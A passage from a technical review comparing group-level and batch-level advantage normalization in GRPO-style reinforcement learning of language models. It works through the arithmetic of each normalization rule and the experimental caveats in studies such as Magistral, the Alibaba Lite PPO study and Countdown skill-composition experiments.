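*Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study led by a team at Alibaba, provides a more controlled comparison. Hu and colleagues cite it first in a section headed "Third-Party Validation", although Jian Hu is also an author of the study.

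The Alibaba team trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, in base and instruction-tuned versions. Each of the 500 training steps used 128 prompts with eight responses per prompt, for a batch of 1,024. The team set the KL penalty to zero, which removes one of the main confounds in the chat experiments. The easy training set had 5,000 problems from GSM8K and the lowest level of MATH. The hard one had 5,000 problems from a larger collection, DeepMath-103K, sampled to favor difficult problems. The team tested the models on six mathematics benchmarks.

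In the most relevant comparison, the team subtracted the group mean in every run and divided by either the group's standard deviation or the batch's. Dividing by the batch's worked better on both easy and hard data, for base models of both sizes. The divisor was apparently the only difference between the two methods.

The evidence for the size of the improvement is weaker. The results are smoothed accuracy curves, and the shaded bands show how much each curve oscillates, not how much separate runs differ. The published configuration lists one seed and one learning rate, 0.000001, with no sign that the team retuned the learning rate for each normalization rule.

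The learning rate matters because the team attributes the result to the batch standard deviation, which they say reduces the size of the gradients and so prevents excessive updates. The arithmetic only partly supports this. With 0/1 rewards and groups of eight, GRPO's multiplier runs from 2 for an evenly split group to 3.02 for the most uneven ones. If the batch rule divides by the standard deviation of the raw rewards, its multiplier is 2 when half the responses in the batch are correct, and it stays below 3.02 while the share of correct responses is between 12.5% and 87.5%. In that range, the batch rule makes smaller updates than GRPO on the most uneven groups. Above it, the batch rule makes larger updates on every group, with a multiplier of 4.6 at 95% correct.

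If smaller updates produced the gain, a lower learning rate might produce it for GRPO as well. A later comparison on small base models gives some support for this, since GRPO and DAPO peaked and then collapsed, which often happens when the steps are too large.

Ge and colleagues made nearly the same controlled comparison on GSM8K and found the opposite order. They ran three seeds, but used a smaller model and half as many prompts per step. Neither team tuned the learning rate separately for each rule. The sign of the effect probably depends on the model, the learning rate and the data, or else the effect is small enough for chance to reverse it.

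### Removing the divisor on easy and hard data

The Alibaba team also tested removing the division by the standard deviation. On easy data, the model soon answered almost everything correctly, so the standard deviation of the rewards became small. Dividing by it inflated the advantages and destabilized training, and removing the division made training more stable and improved accuracy. On hard data, the standard deviation stayed high and the two versions performed about equally.

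Liu and colleagues connect this instability to the difficulty bias described in the Dr. GRPO paper. That bias comes from dividing by each group's own standard deviation, whereas their ablation removed the divisor from the batch-wide rule. GRPO's multiplier can't exceed 3.02 in this setup, however easy the data, but the batch-wide rule's step size keeps growing as rewards become uniform. The ablation is evidence of that growth, and it counts against REINFORCE++ at least as much as against GRPO.

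The description of the test doesn't make clear which mean the team subtracted. According to the text and a figure caption, they started from batch-level normalization, which subtracts the batch mean, but the formula subtracts the mean of the prompt's own responses. If they used the batch mean, differences in prompt difficulty still affected the advantages in the run without a divisor.

In one comparison on easy data, using no divisor beat the batch divisor, and in another, the batch divisor beat the group divisor. Together, these suggest that mean-centring alone would be the best of the three rules for easy data, but the team didn't report a comparison of all three with the same baseline. Their final recipe keeps the batch divisor.

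### A puzzle about reward scale

The same study reports results for plain batch normalization, which is REINFORCE++ without its KL penalty. Group-level normalization worked reliably at every reward scale tested, while batch-level normalization was unstable at some scales and improved more steadily with large rewards. This favors GRPO over the plain variant and is consistent with Hu and colleagues' advice to use the baseline variant for complex tasks.

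The dependence on reward scale is surprising, though, because without a KL penalty, batch-wide advantage normalization cancels any shift or rescaling of the rewards. Runs with different reward scales should therefore differ only through random sampling. A visible difference must come from chance or from some other feature of the code, such as a limit on the size of rewards. If it was chance, equivalent single-seed runs can differ by that much, and the gaps between the other rules in the study would need to be larger to be good evidence of a real difference.

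The team's final recipe, Lite PPO, combines group-mean subtraction, the batch standard deviation and a loss averaged over all tokens. It beat GRPO and DAPO on base models. Lite PPO differs from GRPO in both the divisor and the loss averaging, so this result can't be credited to normalization alone. The recommendation also covers only base models of these sizes. Reinforcement learning improved the instruction-tuned versions by only about 2%, which leaves little room to detect an advantage from any normalization rule.

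When preparing the problems, the team removed many whose answer is "true" or "false", because models often got them right by faulty reasoning. This probably helped GRPO by removing some of the lucky successes on which its reweighting does the most damage.

### A null result from Mistral

*Magistral* describes an ablation of the same choices, which Mistral's developers ran while building their reasoning model. They subtracted the group mean, then either divided by the standard deviation of the minibatch, divided by that of the group, or skipped the division. They saw no significant difference in benchmark scores or in how fast response length grew, and chose minibatch normalization for all their experiments.

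Only the divisor seems to have changed in these ablations. They used no KL penalty and averaged the loss over all the tokens in a group, so GRPO's division by response length couldn't affect the comparison. The minibatch was the whole batch, which made the minibatch rule equivalent to REINFORCE++ with baseline. The report shows the results only as curves and doesn't include the number of seeds, the size of the model used for this ablation, or information on any retuning of the learning rate.

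The training data made a tie between the two methods more likely. The developers started with 699,000 mathematics problems, cut them to 501,000 by removing unsuitable formats, and then selected 38,000 by difficulty. To judge difficulty, they had a model attempt each problem 16 times and dropped those it never solved or almost always solved. They then trained a stronger model on the remaining problems and used it to grade the whole collection again.

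This filter removes prompts with extreme solve rates, where the rules differ most. If every remaining prompt had a solve rate between 0.2 and 0.8, GRPO's weights in large groups would range only from 2 to 2.5. Solve rates shift during training, so the true range was probably wider, but the developers also discarded every group whose responses all earned the same reward.

The developers also removed problems where most attempts agreed on an answer that differed from the official one, since the official answer was then probably wrong. GRPO's extra weight on a lone success is harmful when the answer key is wrong. The Mistral result therefore shows that the divisor matters little on carefully filtered data with exact answers. It is weaker evidence about a collection like Big-Math, where the reference model solved 11.2% of the problems either every time or never.

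### Larger runs and truncated responses

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri and colleagues, 2025) introduced a training recipe called ScaleRL and ran ablations on the scale of 16,000 GPU-hours. Hu and colleagues, who also cite this study in their section on third-party validation, report that it found batch-level normalization "slightly superior in both compute efficiency and final performance" to normalization within a prompt. A slight edge is about what one would expect with 0/1 rewards, because GRPO's weights differ by a factor of less than two between mixed groups (those containing both rewards) at common group sizes.

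The other study, DLER (2025), trains models to reach correct answers with fewer tokens. Hu and colleagues report that when DLER cut off responses at a maximum length, accuracy declined with group-wise normalization and stayed stable with batch-wide normalization.

A plausible reason is that GRPO gives more weight to successes that are more likely to be lucky. A response that the program cuts off never states its answer, so it earns 0. Prompts that need long reasoning therefore produce groups full of zeros with an occasional short success, which is more likely than usual to be a guess. In groups of eight, GRPO gives a lone success 2.65 times the advantage of a success in an evenly split group. A shared divisor gives it 1.75 times as much, so the lone success has about 1.5 times as much relative weight under GRPO. *TRiMS*, which also shortens responses by truncation, uses a batch-wide divisor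 for a similar reason.

In their summary of both studies, Hu and colleagues don't report the size of the difference, the number of seeds or any tuning of the learning rate. They also don't state whether the batch-wide rule subtracted the group mean, so a reader can't tell whether only the divisor changed.

### Small rewards for format

Many reasoning recipes add small bonuses to the 0/1 reward. *Magistral*, for example, gives 0.1 for a correctly formatted response, 0.9 more for a correct answer and 0.1 for staying in the user's language, and subtracts up to 0.1 for excessive length. With rewards like these, the limit on GRPO's amplification no longer holds. If all eight responses to a prompt are wrong and one of them also breaks the format, seven earn 0.1 and one earns 0. The standard deviation is 0.033, so GRPO gives the badly formatted response an advantage of −2.65, the same as a single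 wrong answer among eight would get with a 0/1 reward.

Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, ran into this problem with Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine several given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. For example, it can reach 16 from 4, 3, 2 and 2 with 2 × 2 × 3 + 4. Responses earned 0.1 for the correct format and another 0.9 for a correct expression.

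Small models often learned to collect the 0.1 format reward, stopped reasoning, and gave only short answers. Some runs later began to reason again, but others didn't. Sampling more responses per prompt at the start of training helped the models recover, so the researchers began with 16 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and eight for the 3-billion-parameter model, then reduced both to four after the recovery.

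The main experiments subtracted the group mean without dividing by the group's standard deviation. An ablation on the 1.5-billion-parameter model added the division. The average reward rose to 0.1 at the same pace with and without it for the first 25 steps. But with the division, responses grew longer and stayed longer, the reward stalled, and the final performance was worse.

To find the cause, Park and colleagues trained one model on only the positive normalized advantages and another on only the negative ones. The positive-only model's response lengths followed those of the run without division by the standard deviation, and the negative-only model's followed those of the run with it. The researchers argue that early in training the only rewards are 0 and 0.1, so the division makes advantages up to 20 times larger. A large negative advantage lowers the probability of every token in the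 response, including the end token. Once the end token is unlikely enough, the model keeps writing after it has given its answer.

The factor of 20 is correct for groups of four in verl, the library they used, when one response differs from the other three. In the groups of 16 at the start of training, the same formula gives a factor of up to 40.

AdamW complicates this explanation because it cancels much of any scaling factor that all prompts share. The relative weights of the two kinds of reward may matter more. Without the division, a lone correct response among well-formatted wrong ones scores 0.9 above the others, while a lone well-formatted response scores only 0.1 above the others. With the division, both get the same advantage, so the model learns as much from formatting as from arithmetic. The drawback of omitting the division is that the model may learn too little from formatting,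 as in the GDPO paper's tool-calling runs, where it never learned the format under mean-centring alone.

In the first steps, while every reward in the batch is 0 or 0.1, the batch's standard deviation is about 0.05 or less, so REINFORCE++ with baseline would also multiply the centred rewards by 20 or more. The two methods differ once some answers are correct. If 5% of the responses earn 1 and the rest are split evenly between 0.1 and 0, the batch-wide multiplier falls to about 5, while GRPO still multiplies by about 20 in groups whose responses differ only in format. The Countdown result is direct evidence against dividing by the group's standard deviation, but only indirect evidence for dividing by the batch's.

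The Countdown result also helps explain why GRPO's responses grow longer. In the Dr. GRPO experiments, the likely cause was dividing by response length. In Countdown, dividing by the standard deviation lengthened responses on its own, through its effect on the size of the negative updates. Park and colleagues saw a similar trend with another model.

The ablation changes only the divisor. The main runs used a learning rate of 0.000001. In describing the ablation, the researchers mention neither separate tuning nor the number of seeds. They used three seeds in the main experiments but discarded unstable runs, which left two for each of the smaller models. If they also discarded runs in the ablation, the comparison would omit failures that normalization might make more or less common.

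### Partial credit for correct steps

Rewards for intermediate steps cause larger distortions. *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a process reward model, a network that judges each step of a solution, to find the first mistake in a wrong response. It then gives partial credit for the steps before the mistake. In a sample of 3,000 wrong responses, 88% had at least one correct step before the first mistake, and the correct steps made up 34% of the solution on average.

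Under this rule, a token has a value of 1 in a correct response, α (between 0 and 1) in the credited part of a wrong response, and 0 otherwise. The program averages these values over each response and subtracts the group's mean from each token's value. The researchers omit GRPO's division because, they write, the standard deviation "could have extreme large value in some cases". This is probably a slip, since the averages lie between 0 and 1 and their standard deviation can't exceed 0.5. The likely problem is a very small standard deviation, because dividing by it makes the advantages extremely large.

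Dividing by the standard deviation can make advantages very large. Suppose that α is 0.5 and all eight responses to a prompt are wrong, with credited parts that make up 30%, 31% and so on up to 37% of their tokens. The responses' average token rewards then run from 0.15 to 0.185, with a mean of 0.1675 and a standard deviation of 0.0115. Dividing by the standard deviation would give every credited token an advantage of +29 and every other token −14.6, compared with +0.33 and −0.17 without the division.

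These values far exceed 2.65, the usual limit for a group of eight. That limit applies when the program standardizes the same numbers that it uses as advantages. Here the program divides each token's advantage by a measure of how much the responses' averages differ, and token values vary much more than those averages. Eight similar partial solutions are therefore enough to produce a very large update, even though nothing in the group distinguishes a better response from a worse one.

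Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch would avoid this as long as the batch contains both correct and wrong responses. If that standard deviation were 0.35, the credited tokens in the example would get advantages of about +0.95. If the model failed nearly every prompt, the batch standard deviation would also be small and the advantages would become large again. It would usually stay above this group's 0.0115, though, because the length of the credited part differs between prompts.

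*Magistral* shows that finer rewards aren't necessarily worthwhile, even with a better divisor. Its developers trained a 24-billion-parameter model for 250 steps on code problems, with a reward equal to the share of tests that the program passed. Because fewer groups had identical rewards, they discarded a third as much data as with all-or-nothing rewards, but the model scored 2% lower on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. They normalized over the minibatch throughout, so the group's standard deviation can't explain the lower score. They suspect that partial rewards sometimes reinforce wrong solutions.
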